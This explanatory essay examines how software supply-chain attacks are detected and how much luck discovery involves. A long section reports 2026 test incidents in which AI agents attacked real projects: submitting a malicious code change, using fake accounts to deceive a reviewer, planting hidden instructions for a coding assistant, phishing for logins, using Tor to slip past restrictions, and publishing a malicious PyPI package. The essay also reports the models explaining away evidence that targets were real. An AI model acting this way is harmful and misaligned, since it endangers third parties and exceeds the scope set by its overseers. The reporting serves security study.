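On 8 September 2025 Josh Junon, a developer known online as qix, fell for an email asking him to reset the two-factor login on his npm account. From about 13:00 UTC the attacker used the account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages. They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. Breached.company's *The great npm heist* gives weekly downloads of 300 million for chalk and 357.6 million for debug. The malicious code ran in web browsers and hijacked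 cryptocurrency wallets.

According to Snyk's *npm supply chain attack via open source maintainer compromise*, somebody warned Junon on Bluesky at 14:16, and he confirmed the break-in an hour later. npm acknowledged the break-in at 17:17 and told him at 19:59 that it had removed every affected version.

*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Wiz, puts the exposure at only about two hours. That probably describes most of the packages, since Junon began removing them around 15:00, while Snyk's timeline runs until the last one was gone. In those two hours, the malware reached about 10% of the computing environments that Wiz monitors. About 99% of all the monitored environments used some version of the affected packages.

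Accounts differ on how the attack came to light. Breached.company says it was discovered because developers' builds began to fail with the error "fetch is not defined". The malware used fetch, a function for contacting a server, which older versions of Node.js lack. The article also says the malware checked whether it was in a browser so that it would stay inactive elsewhere. Both claims can be true only if some of the code wasn't subject to that check. The error resembles the warning that exposed event-stream, as both appeared only in certain versions of Node.js.

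The security company Aikido probably detected the attack before the failed builds exposed it. In Aikido's *We got lucky*, a researcher at the company describes first seeing alerts about the packages on its internal monitoring dashboard. Breached.company's own timeline puts Aikido's detection at 13:21, about 21 minutes after the first malicious release. The Bluesky warning, reproduced in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, came from Aikido's Charlie Eriksen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* credits "other users" more generally.

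Automated registry scanning probably found the attack, and failed builds probably gave developers another way to find it. It was therefore discovered about 21 minutes after release, or at most 76 minutes if we count only from the first release to the warning.

The same attacker apparently also took over the account behind duckdb, a database package. Its poisoned versions stayed available for seven to nine hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025). They carried the same kind of malware, so the difference in how long the packages stayed available may reflect how many people use each one and how quickly its maintainers respond.

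### LiteLLM and Axios

LiteLLM is a Python component that lets programs use AI models from many companies. In March 2026 attackers poisoned it, and the malware was reportedly discovered because it used up all the memory on a computer. If that account is right, a programming mistake exposed the attack, because someone stealing passwords gains nothing by crashing the victim's machine. A user would then have noticed the problem, as with event-stream and xz.

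LiteLLM was compromised again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen GitHub login tokens both to submit and to approve malicious packages. Because the theft let them do both, the approval step offered little protection.

In March, attackers also poisoned Axios, a JavaScript component for making web requests. An estimated 12 million GitHub repositories use it, directly or through other components, according to rfxn's *axios npm supply chain attack*. The malicious versions installed a program for controlling the victim's computer, with separate variants for three operating systems. Users first reported the problem at about 02:00 UTC, and the versions were gone by 03:29.

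Those 89 minutes run from the first report to removal, so they exclude the time from release to discovery. News stories about such attacks often give only the total time a package was available, which combines the two periods. For chalk and debug, detection took perhaps 21 minutes and complete removal took almost seven hours, so faster scanning alone would have saved very little time.

### Minutes of tampering at AOMEI

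AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. It regularly contacts AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. One settings file specifies which package the program should download, and another specifies what it should display or run. Attackers with access to the servers changed both files, waited a few minutes and restored the originals.

The program checked the downloaded package against a checksum, but the checksum was in the same settings file as the download address, so the attackers could change both. At Codecov, the attacker could not change the correct checksum. AOMEI's program used an encrypted connection, but that only proves which server sent a file, and here the file came from the genuine server.

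The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed periods of tampering in 2026: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) dates the whole campaign from April to July and describes it as the first supply-chain compromise with such short windows that its researchers had seen. Codecov's script had also alternated between poisoned and clean versions.

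Short windows limit the number of victims, but they limit the number of inspectors just as much. Suppose each copy of the program checks for updates once a day at a random time. A ten-minute window reaches 10 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 0.7% of copies. A researcher who downloads the settings files once a day has the same 0.7% chance of seeing the altered ones. With hourly downloads, the chance of catching at least one of the three windows is

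1 − (50/60 × 54/60 × 55/60) ≈ 31%.

AOMEI could have caught all three by checking its own files every five minutes, a remedy that would have helped Codecov too.

### What evidence was left

ManageEngine, which sells endpoint-detection software, found the attack before Google investigated it. Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, report that ManageEngine's software recorded Backupper installing a remote-control program at one customer on 28 May. The same sequence appeared at an unrelated customer in another country. On 7 June one of the two customers asked about it.

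By then the program that had installed the malware had deleted itself, VirusTotal had no copy with the same hash, and AOMEI's server was offering genuine files again. But ManageEngine's telemetry had recorded which program started which, where the files were and whether they were signed. An unsigned program had run from a folder meant for pop-up content, and had arrived there by the same steps as AOMEI's ordinary promotional material. From this the researchers worked out that the malware had come through AOMEI's own delivery system. They later found a matching sample by searching for a product name inside the file.

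ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that AOMEI at first suggested somebody had intercepted and changed the update on its way to the customer. Interception is unlikely, because two unrelated customers in different countries had received the malware at about the same time. AOMEI fixed what it called potential vulnerabilities without finding the cause, and the attackers struck at least twice more.

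In July ManageEngine gave AOMEI the exact time of the tampering. AOMEI then found traces of the intruders by examining its server logs and comparing files. The logs had presumably held some of this evidence already, but a busy update server records an enormous number of ordinary requests, and AOMEI had not known which few minutes to examine. CCleaner's DNS records also became useful once somebody knew what to look for.

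Google's investigators searched their own telemetry for other victims and found affected organisations in 11 countries. They could also follow the attackers as they changed where the downloads were hosted. Mitchell (2026), in *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack*, reports that the downloads came first from Alibaba's cloud storage, then from domains chosen to look like the vendor's, and once from Google's own storage service. A company that keeps records of its outgoing connections can search them for these addresses.

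The victims' computers also held evidence, because the malware created a scheduled task to restart itself and the backdoor remained after AOMEI's server was clean. Some machines would have shown nothing, since the malware stopped if the computer seemed to be in China or ran certain security products. Google thinks there were more windows it did not see.

### The window, the campaign and the victim

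| What is measured | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest confirmed window | 28 May, 05:40 UTC | 28 May, 05:50 UTC | 10 minutes |
| All three confirmed windows | | | 21 minutes in total |
| First to last confirmed window | 28 May | 20 July | 53 days |
| Release to discovery | 28 May at the latest | June, on or after the 7th | at least 10 days |
| Discovery to disclosure | June, on or after the 7th | 15 October | 107 to 130 days |
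| A victim of the first confirmed window, still infected when Google published | 28 May | 15 October | 140 days |

We date the discovery to June because the 28 May alerts were recorded before anyone recognised a compromise. If the tampering began in April, as Google reports, at least 38 days passed between release and discovery.

The length of a window mainly determines how many computers download the malware and how likely an outside check is to catch it. The length of the campaign shows how long the attackers could keep returning to the server. Neither measures a victim's dwell time, which could continue long after both had ended. On 20 October AOMEI said it had not yet identified or notified the affected customers.

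The attackers who hijacked updates of Notepad++, a text editor, sent malware only to selected users, so anyone else who tested an update at any time would have received a clean file. According to the developers' statement of 2 February 2026, as summarised by Kaspersky (2026), intruders had compromised the editor's hosting provider from June to September 2025 and kept some access until December. TechNadu's *Notepad++ Hijacking Incident Deploying Backdoor, Linked to Lotus Blossom Group Campaign* reports that Kaspersky saw attacks on about a dozen machines, and quotes an outside expert as saying that the attackers selected victims by internet address.

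### MALFEX and the Magento extensions

The MALFEX campaign appears to be the work of one person, who published 12 packages on npm from August 2023. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reports that the security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx identified eight of them as malicious. These eight installed programs that controlled Windows computers or stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Ahmed's *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (2026) described CloudSEK's findings on 30 September 2026, so the campaign was public by then, about 37 months after it began.

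Some packages may have stayed hidden for less than 37 months, because the first may have been harmless and npm had removed five of the eight malicious ones by early October. The best-documented case is function-flag, which first appeared in July 2024 and was still available in October 2026. It accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. If its first version was already malicious and nobody had recognised it earlier, it took about 26 months to discover.

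The packages were not especially well hidden. One package's description named its creators as the "Malfex team". Installing function-flag ran a script, a sign scanners commonly look for. The script drew decorative text, and the choice of a font called Bloody triggered a hidden routine that downloaded and ran a Windows program. Another package, function-color, contained no malware but listed function-flag as a dependency, so a scanner that examined only function-color would have found nothing.

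MALFEX probably lasted because so few people encountered it. Its eight packages were downloaded 40,767 times in three years, about as many downloads as the debug package averages in 70 seconds. The number of victims is probably lower still, because scanners and automated copying services also download packages.

Incomplete warnings may also have helped. Many tools alert developers only to versions listed in public advisories, and eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover some of the threats. If npm removes a package without an advisory, a developer who has already installed it may never find out. Even for the chalk and debug attack, OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025) dates GitHub's review of the advisory for one affected package to a week after the attack.

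More of the attacker's activity became known after the exposure. The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) describes another linked package, which put its malicious code in a compiled Windows file. Another long-running npm campaign came from a different attacker, who stole source code from cryptocurrency developers. Checkmarx linked that attacker to activity that may have gone undetected since 2021.

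Extensions for Magento, a program for running online shops, reportedly carried a backdoor for about six years before anyone used it. The case became public in 2025. Monitoring cannot detect a backdoor that does nothing, so someone would have had to examine the extensions' code to find it during those years.

### Why some attacks last hours and others years

An attack that reaches more computers can be discovered much sooner, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each infected computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of leading someone to recognise the attack. The expected wait is about 14 minutes with a million infected computers, but 833 days with a dozen, as in the attacks Kaspersky saw through Notepad++.

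If the malware were a thousand times less noticeable, the million computers would take about ten days to expose it. If it does nothing, the chance of noticing it on any one computer is close to zero, and the software's popularity helps only by attracting people who inspect the code. The ASUS backdoor, for example, was silent on nearly all the computers it reached.

The calculation assumes that each computer offers an independent chance of discovery. This is too optimistic, because a million computers with the same security product may all miss the same malicious package. The calculation also leaves out registry scanners, which can catch a package before many people install it. Popular packages are installed on more computers where an attack could be discovered, and researchers also have more reason to look at an alert about `debug` than at one about `function-flag`.

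Large-scale credential theft is hard to hide because the malware has to read passwords or keys and send them somewhere, and either step can trigger an alarm. Worms are even harder to hide because they use the stolen credentials to poison more packages, and each additional package gives scanners another chance to recognise the code. Unit 42 describes this kind of spreading as a main change in attacks on npm since Shai-Hulud, and counts at least 32 packages in a single attack on 1 June 2026.

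Attackers who want passwords may accept early discovery, because those stolen in the first hour can still be useful after the package is removed. Spies who want access for years have more reason to limit the recipients or wait. But the AOMEI attackers limited their exposure to minutes and still triggered endpoint detection on the day of the first confirmed window, because their malware installed a remote-control program customers had not asked for.

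## Supply-chain attacks by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that an AI agent it was testing had tried to put malware into a real open-source project. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a command line and the internet. Four days earlier the American company Anthropic had found that an agent in one of its own tests had published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI. Both agents ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and were trying to solve hacking exercises. Nobody had told them to attack real software.

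A student recognised the first attack, and PyPI's automatic defences removed the second package within an hour, but neither discovery showed that an AI agent was responsible. AISI learned this from an alert on its own network. Anthropic learned it from a search of old records, which it began only because another company had disclosed an incident.

### The malicious change to myNetwork

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must reach a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them,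 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code accepted. The agent spent 34 hours on this, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It had seen a domain in the range's DNS records that a real developer, known as ancaferro, used for email. It wrongly concluded that infecting ancaferro's projects would give it control of the machine it had to break into, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

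The agent used a GitHub account called miraholt31 to submit a pull request (a proposed code change) to ancaferro's project myNetwork. The change contained a dropper, a program that installs further malware. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned ancaferro about it. The agent then altered the code to look harmless, said the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing, and kept urging ancaferro to accept the change. It also joined the discussion from a second account, lbrandt-dev, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and approved of it.

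Demir thought he was arguing with two people, and their replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. Ancaferro then closed the pull request. In its summary, AISI credits the human maintainer with catching the code, but SC Media reports that the warning came from Demir.

The agent's accounts were new and lacked the record of useful work that Jia Tan had built up before the xz backdoor. Anyone who ran the agent's code safely could also see what it did. Even so, the agent's second account nearly persuaded the one person who had noticed the problem. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

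The agent also posted an issue on myPhotos, another of ancaferro's projects, with hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. Demir found that too. The agent sent emails to ancaferro and a second developer, some with malicious downloads, to steal GitHub logins that would let it accept its own change. All of these attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it noted that several failed narrowly because people were careful, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

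### The alert about Tor

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the tests began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, about three days earlier.

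AISI's monitoring detected the route the data took, not the malicious code. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would probably not have looked suspicious. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, including when it created fake accounts. Demir may have unknowingly contributed to the alert if his objections led the agent to create more accounts.

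AISI had no system for reading the agents' messages as they appeared. According to Mitchell, the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, an average of about 1,700 per run. AISI has since said it will add monitoring that can block actions during a test.

GitHub had also suspended an account that an agent had used to create several malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. The suspension did not lead AISI to the attack, and AISI later had to tell GitHub what had happened. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so ending one run would not necessarily have ended the activity.

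myNetwork would have been safe even without the Tor alert, but its developers would have remembered the episode as a failed attack by an unknown person. If Demir had not been involved, ancaferro might have accepted the code before AISI stopped the agent on 28 July. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, without naming Demir or the project.

### The package on PyPI

In Anthropic's test, the agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The agent was told that it had no internet access, but a connection had been left open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

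The agent found that the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's machines would install it.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller account of the run, which lasted 1,881 actions. The agent had settled on its plan by about action 70 but did not publish the package until about action 1,400. In between, it was mostly trying to open a PyPI account. This required an email address, and the agent needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted and published three versions of the package.

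Fifteen real systems installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials in the process, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package in less than an hour. The September account originally gave the time as about 90 minutes, but Anthropic corrected it on 10 September.

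The quick removal fits the pattern of the npm attacks, but scanning also let this attack reach its only known victim. A scanner has to run suspicious code to see what it does, so anything that code can reach is at risk.

The removal also did not lead anyone to Anthropic. A registry can recognise and delete a malicious package without knowing who uploaded it, and an account opened with a disposable email address offers few clues about its owner.

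### Anthropic's searches of its own records

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, including the PyPI package. The other two were direct break-ins at companies, not supply-chain attacks. The earliest activity dated from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

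Anthropic could find the incidents in a day because it had a record of every action the agents took and much of the reasoning behind those actions. Investigators of human attacks almost never have such a record. The incidents had stayed hidden for weeks or months because nobody had looked for them, although Anthropic had the evidence the whole time.

The first search missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The intrusion was not a supply-chain attack either. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into an unrelated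 machine with a password it found there.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is much stronger evidence than the first search could provide.

| Case | What is measured | Start | End | Length |
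|---|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork | First unauthorised activity to AISI's discovery | 25 July | 28 July | about 3 days |
| PyPI package | Release to removal | publication | removal | less than an hour |
| Earliest activity in Anthropic's July review | Intrusion to Anthropic's discovery | April | 24 July | at least 85 days |
| Opus 4.6 intrusion | Intrusion to Anthropic's discovery | January | August | at least 182 days |

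myNetwork has no release-to-discovery time because the malicious code never reached users. The hour given for the PyPI package is how long other people could install it, not how long Anthropic took to learn that its own model had made it.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew the internet was real

In July, Anthropic leaned towards the view that the agent sincerely believed PyPI was part of the exercise. In that case, the main lesson is that Anthropic should have sealed its test environment. The incident would reveal more about how the model might behave elsewhere if the agent had reason to know it wasn't part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

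Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

Anthropic tested this reasoning by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it explained them away once it was committed to a plan.

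The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

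A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task, and found no sign that the model had goals of its own. AISI is less certain about the myNetwork agent, whose reasoning gave mixed evidence about when it understood that it was dealing with real people.

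### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

A handful of accidents cannot show how often models would attempt such attacks, so AISI built a simulation to measure this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) compared that OpenAI model with two of its predecessors.

An automated system wrote 100 scenarios. Each gave the model a difficult hacking exercise, a list of networks it could attack, and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Most also began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, without suggesting a supply-chain attack. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the model's safeguards off. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up everything the tested model saw, including websites, command output and maintainers' replies, and nothing reached the real internet.

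In the most serious runs, GPT-6 Astra noticed that part of its target resembled a real open-source project and proposed attacking that project. It researched the maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, created a fake identity and submitted the code with a misleading explanation. Sometimes it offered harmless contributions first, or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. These rates might have been higher in longer tests, because many runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account.

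Clearer instructions greatly reduced attempted attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to such behaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%), each time directly violating the instructions.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. GPT-6 Astra always received the same automated message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

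Newer models do not always behave worse, despite the rise from 0% to 29%. In Anthropic's simulations of similar exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures cannot be compared with AISI's, because the scenarios were different and Anthropic's were designed to provoke bad behaviour. They suggest, however, that training can reduce the problem as models become more capable.

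The main doubt about the AISI study is that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the simulation. It often discussed whether its surroundings were real, correctly pointed out some errors in them, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. It seems to have done so more often than the older models, so part of the increase in attacks may come from a better ability to spot a simulation rather than a greater willingness to attack real projects.

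Souly and colleagues still consider the results worrying. The model sometimes attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. It also reported errors that did not exist, such as claiming that a digest had 63 characters when it had the correct 64. An attack outside the permitted networks broke its instructions whether or not the target was real. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when the internet was real, which is another reason not to dismiss the results.

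The study measured how often models attempted an attack, not how long an attack would have stayed hidden. An AI model played the maintainers, so its decisions to accept or reject malicious code are weak evidence of what ancaferro or another real developer would do.

### Short tasks without safeguards

All of these tests ran without the filters normally used on the public versions of the models. Anthropic reports that its public filters would have blocked its main incidents, and that its other monitors would have caught them with varying reliability. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The real incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks would occur in ordinary use, but they show that current models can carry out most of the steps without human help.

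The agents also worked quickly. Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the myNetwork attempt took 34 hours, while the xz backdoor took more than two years to prepare. An agent that has to find a secret before its session ends gains nothing by waiting for months or by limiting its malware to a few selected victims. The PyPI agent did not try to hide what it had done. The myNetwork agent tried to hide its actions only after Demir challenged it, and it did so to get the code accepted. None of the agents was trying to keep a backdoor hidden for months, so the speed with which defenders stopped them is weak evidence of how quickly they would stop an agent that was.

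## What gave the attackers away, and how much was luck

The table lists the main compromises that reached users, from the fastest discovery to the slowest. LiteLLM is last because its timing is uncertain. The table leaves out the malicious code from the 2026 AI tests because it reached hardly anyone.

| Case | Trigger | Mode of discovery | Release to discovery | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
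| chalk and debug, 2025 | Suspicious code in new releases | Automated registry scanning | about 21 minutes | Routine check |
| AOMEI, 2026 | A backup program installed a remote-control program | Security-company telemetry | at least 10 days | Needed action |
| NetSarang, 2017 | Strange DNS lookups | Alert at a victim | 17 days | Needed action |
| 3CX on Windows, 2023 | A telephone app contacted attackers' servers and installed malware | Security-company telemetry | 20 to 26 days | Needed action |
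| CCleaner, 2017 | A program loaded hidden code straight into memory | Security-company telemetry | 28 days | Side effect |
| xz, 2024 | A login program used too much processor time | Observation by a developer | 33 days | Side effect |
| event-stream, 2018 | An unexpected warning | Observation by developers | 46 days | Side effect |
| Codecov, 2021 | A checksum that did not match | Observation by a user | 60 days | Routine check |
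| ASUS, 2019 | Code hidden inside a signed program | Security-company telemetry | 213 to 242 days | Routine check |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A second phone on an employee's account | Alert at a victim | about 263 days | Needed action |
| X_TRADER, 2023 | The break-in at 3CX | Investigation of another attack | 514 to 526 days | Needed action |
| Crypto AG, 2020 | The agencies' own histories | Leak and journalism | almost 50 years, from purchase to full exposure | Leak |
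| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A computer ran out of memory | Observation by a user | no firm figure | Mistake |

A needed action is a step the attack required, such as contacting a server or using a stolen login. A side effect is something the malware caused that the attackers had no use for. A mistake is an error they could easily have avoided. A routine check examines files whether or not anything seems wrong.

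All three side effects came from the attackers' efforts to hide. The CCleaner malware loaded code straight into memory, the event-stream malware used encryption, and the xz backdoor disguised function names. Such techniques make malware harder to find by reading code, but they can make it easier to notice when it runs. Andres Freund said on Oxide and Friends that he probably would not have noticed anything wrong if the xz backdoor had been less disguised.

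### Debatable classifications

The SolarWinds attackers needed to log in as a FireEye employee, but they may not have needed to register a phone. At the think tank where Volexity investigated, the same group had used a stolen key to bypass the phone check. If that would also have worked at FireEye, registering the phone was a mistake. *The Great Russia Hack 4*, a 2021 blog post, emphasizes how little gave them away: "All it took was a cell phone appearing in the wrong place". FireEye would have had much less to notice without the phone. Kevin Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that an intruder who logs in as an employee is far harder to detect when everybody works from home.

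The xz symptom could also count as a mistake, because the backdoor looked up many more names at start-up than it needed. Freund had the impression that less experienced people had overused techniques that others had built for them. The event-stream warning could count as a mistake too, since a different function would have avoided it. But Node.js added that warning only after the attacker had published the code, so avoiding it would have taken some foresight.

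Mandiant found the X_TRADER compromise because the attackers used it to break into 3CX, not because of anything X_TRADER itself did. The attackers wanted access in order to use it, so this exposure came from a necessary action. The clue in the CCleaner case could also be reclassified from a side effect to a necessary action, since malware has to load its code somehow.

A Codecov customer discovered the compromise through a routine check that hardly anyone else made. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* therefore lists the case with event-stream and xz as malicious code found by chance. The label describes how the code was found, not how often people make such checks.

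Depending on these decisions, attackers' mistakes account for one to four of the 13 cases, and actions the attackers needed to take account for three to six. The table includes only discovered attacks, so it cannot show how common each type is among all attacks.

### A test for luck

A discovery can look lucky because the person who made it was in an unusual position. But for everyone else, it was lucky only to the extent that no one else would have noticed the compromise soon, and before it did serious harm.

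The test for luck does not consider the discoverer's merit. Bryan Cantrill credited Freund's persistence, but if few others would have been as persistent, Linux users were lucky that he was the one who saw the symptom.

**xz.** Before other PostgreSQL releases, Freund had spent more time finishing his own work and reviewing code. If he had done the same this time, he might not have been measuring performance at all. He began looking into the processor use on a day when he had no meetings, and he stopped and restarted a couple of times.

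Other people already had enough evidence. Freund later reread the Valgrind report from February and concluded that it would have been enough on its own. It showed calls leading from a program's start-up code into liblzma, which made no sense. Fedora's packagers had a similar clue and did not recognise it either.

Somebody would probably have found the backdoor eventually, as Freund thought, but it is much more doubtful that anybody would have found it before it did serious harm. Ubuntu's long-term support release was only weeks away, and the attackers were already fixing the faults that made the backdoor visible.

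**SolarWinds.** According to The Record, Senator Mark Warner said a few weeks after the disclosure that the intrusion would still have been undetected without FireEye. At the hearing in February 2021, he raised the same point as a question. Marco Rubio thought the operation might still have been running "unfettered".

These senators' claim is better supported than most of its kind, because three other organisations had already examined compromised Orion servers without recognising the backdoor. If FireEye had missed it too, another organisation was unlikely to find it soon. FireEye cut the espionage short, but only after serious harm had been done.

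The attackers contributed to their own discovery by breaking into FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins. Mandia said that almost all of the nearly 100 people on the case had about 10,000 hours of experience each. The attackers had a reason to accept that risk because they wanted FireEye's tools and documents, so it was not pure chance that they faced such experienced investigators. The public also relied on FireEye's willingness to disclose the breach, which Warner pointed out the company did without being required to.

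**Codecov.** Any customer could have compared the checksums while the altered script was online, as the one who reported it did, because this took no rare skills or unusual computer. That makes the discovery easier to repeat than Freund's. But the script was online on and off for 60 days before anyone told Codecov, so another report might have taken months. Codecov also fails the second half of the test, because the script began stealing passwords on the first day. An earlier or later discovery would mainly have changed how many passwords were stolen.

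### The dispute over xz

Schneier's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls the discovery extraordinarily lucky. A volunteer stumbled on a symptom that was easy to overlook and even easier to ignore, a few weeks before the new version would have reached most of the internet's servers. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable agrees in Insurance Journal's *Why Near-Miss Cyberattack Put US Officials and Tech Industry on Edge* (2024), saying, "We really dodged a bullet". Just Security's *Software Backdoor Is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity* argues that defenders often depend on luck to catch other attacks, too, before anyone uses them. The academic study *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) also describes a "stroke of luck".

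Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepted most of these facts but was more hopeful. *Linus and Dirk chat about AI, XZ, hardware, and more* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports him saying that nobody had explicit safeguards in place to catch such an attack and that a developer came across it at random. But he thought random discovery was good, because attackers can try to work around fixed rules. He saw the speed of the discovery as a sign of "a fairly strong amount of stability".

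Torvalds did not think every project was equally safe. About 1,000 people take part in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, while many other projects are run by one person or a handful. He said the kernel's practices cannot apply to 99% of them. Still, a library with a single maintainer can have many observers if enough people run it. xz was one of these small projects, and the person who found its backdoor was a user of a Linux distribution that included it, not one of its developers.

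Tidelift's *Is xz actually an open source success story* goes further and presents the case as proof that open source works. Tidelift, which pays open-source maintainers, argues that a community member found the backdoor because the code was open to inspection, and that similar sabotage inside a commercial company would have been far less likely to be discovered in time.

The first part of this argument is overstated, because Freund first noticed a problem in a running program, not in its source code. Openness became important afterwards, when he could rebuild xz, compare versions and see who had added the test files. FireEye's staff, by contrast, had only Orion's finished program to take apart. Schneier also grants that Freund found the problem in time because xz was open source. Cantrill suggested that openness had also helped by forcing the attackers to use elaborate disguises, which slowed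 the program down. Freund disagreed, because the tricks that hid the code during the build had no effect on how fast it ran.

Both sides want more support for maintainers and mostly agree on what happened, but they disagree about how much anyone should rely on it happening again.

### Many observers

O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* states the hopeful view: "You really only need one set of eyeballs". On this view, nobody can predict who will spot a compromise, but if enough people look, somebody probably will.

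The rough calculation for popular packages rested on the same idea, which a simple model makes exact. Suppose that *n* machines run the compromised software, and that each has a chance *p* per day of leading somebody to expose the attack. If the machines are independent, the chance that none of them does so on a given day is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The daily chance of discovery is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

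and the mean wait is one day divided by that chance.

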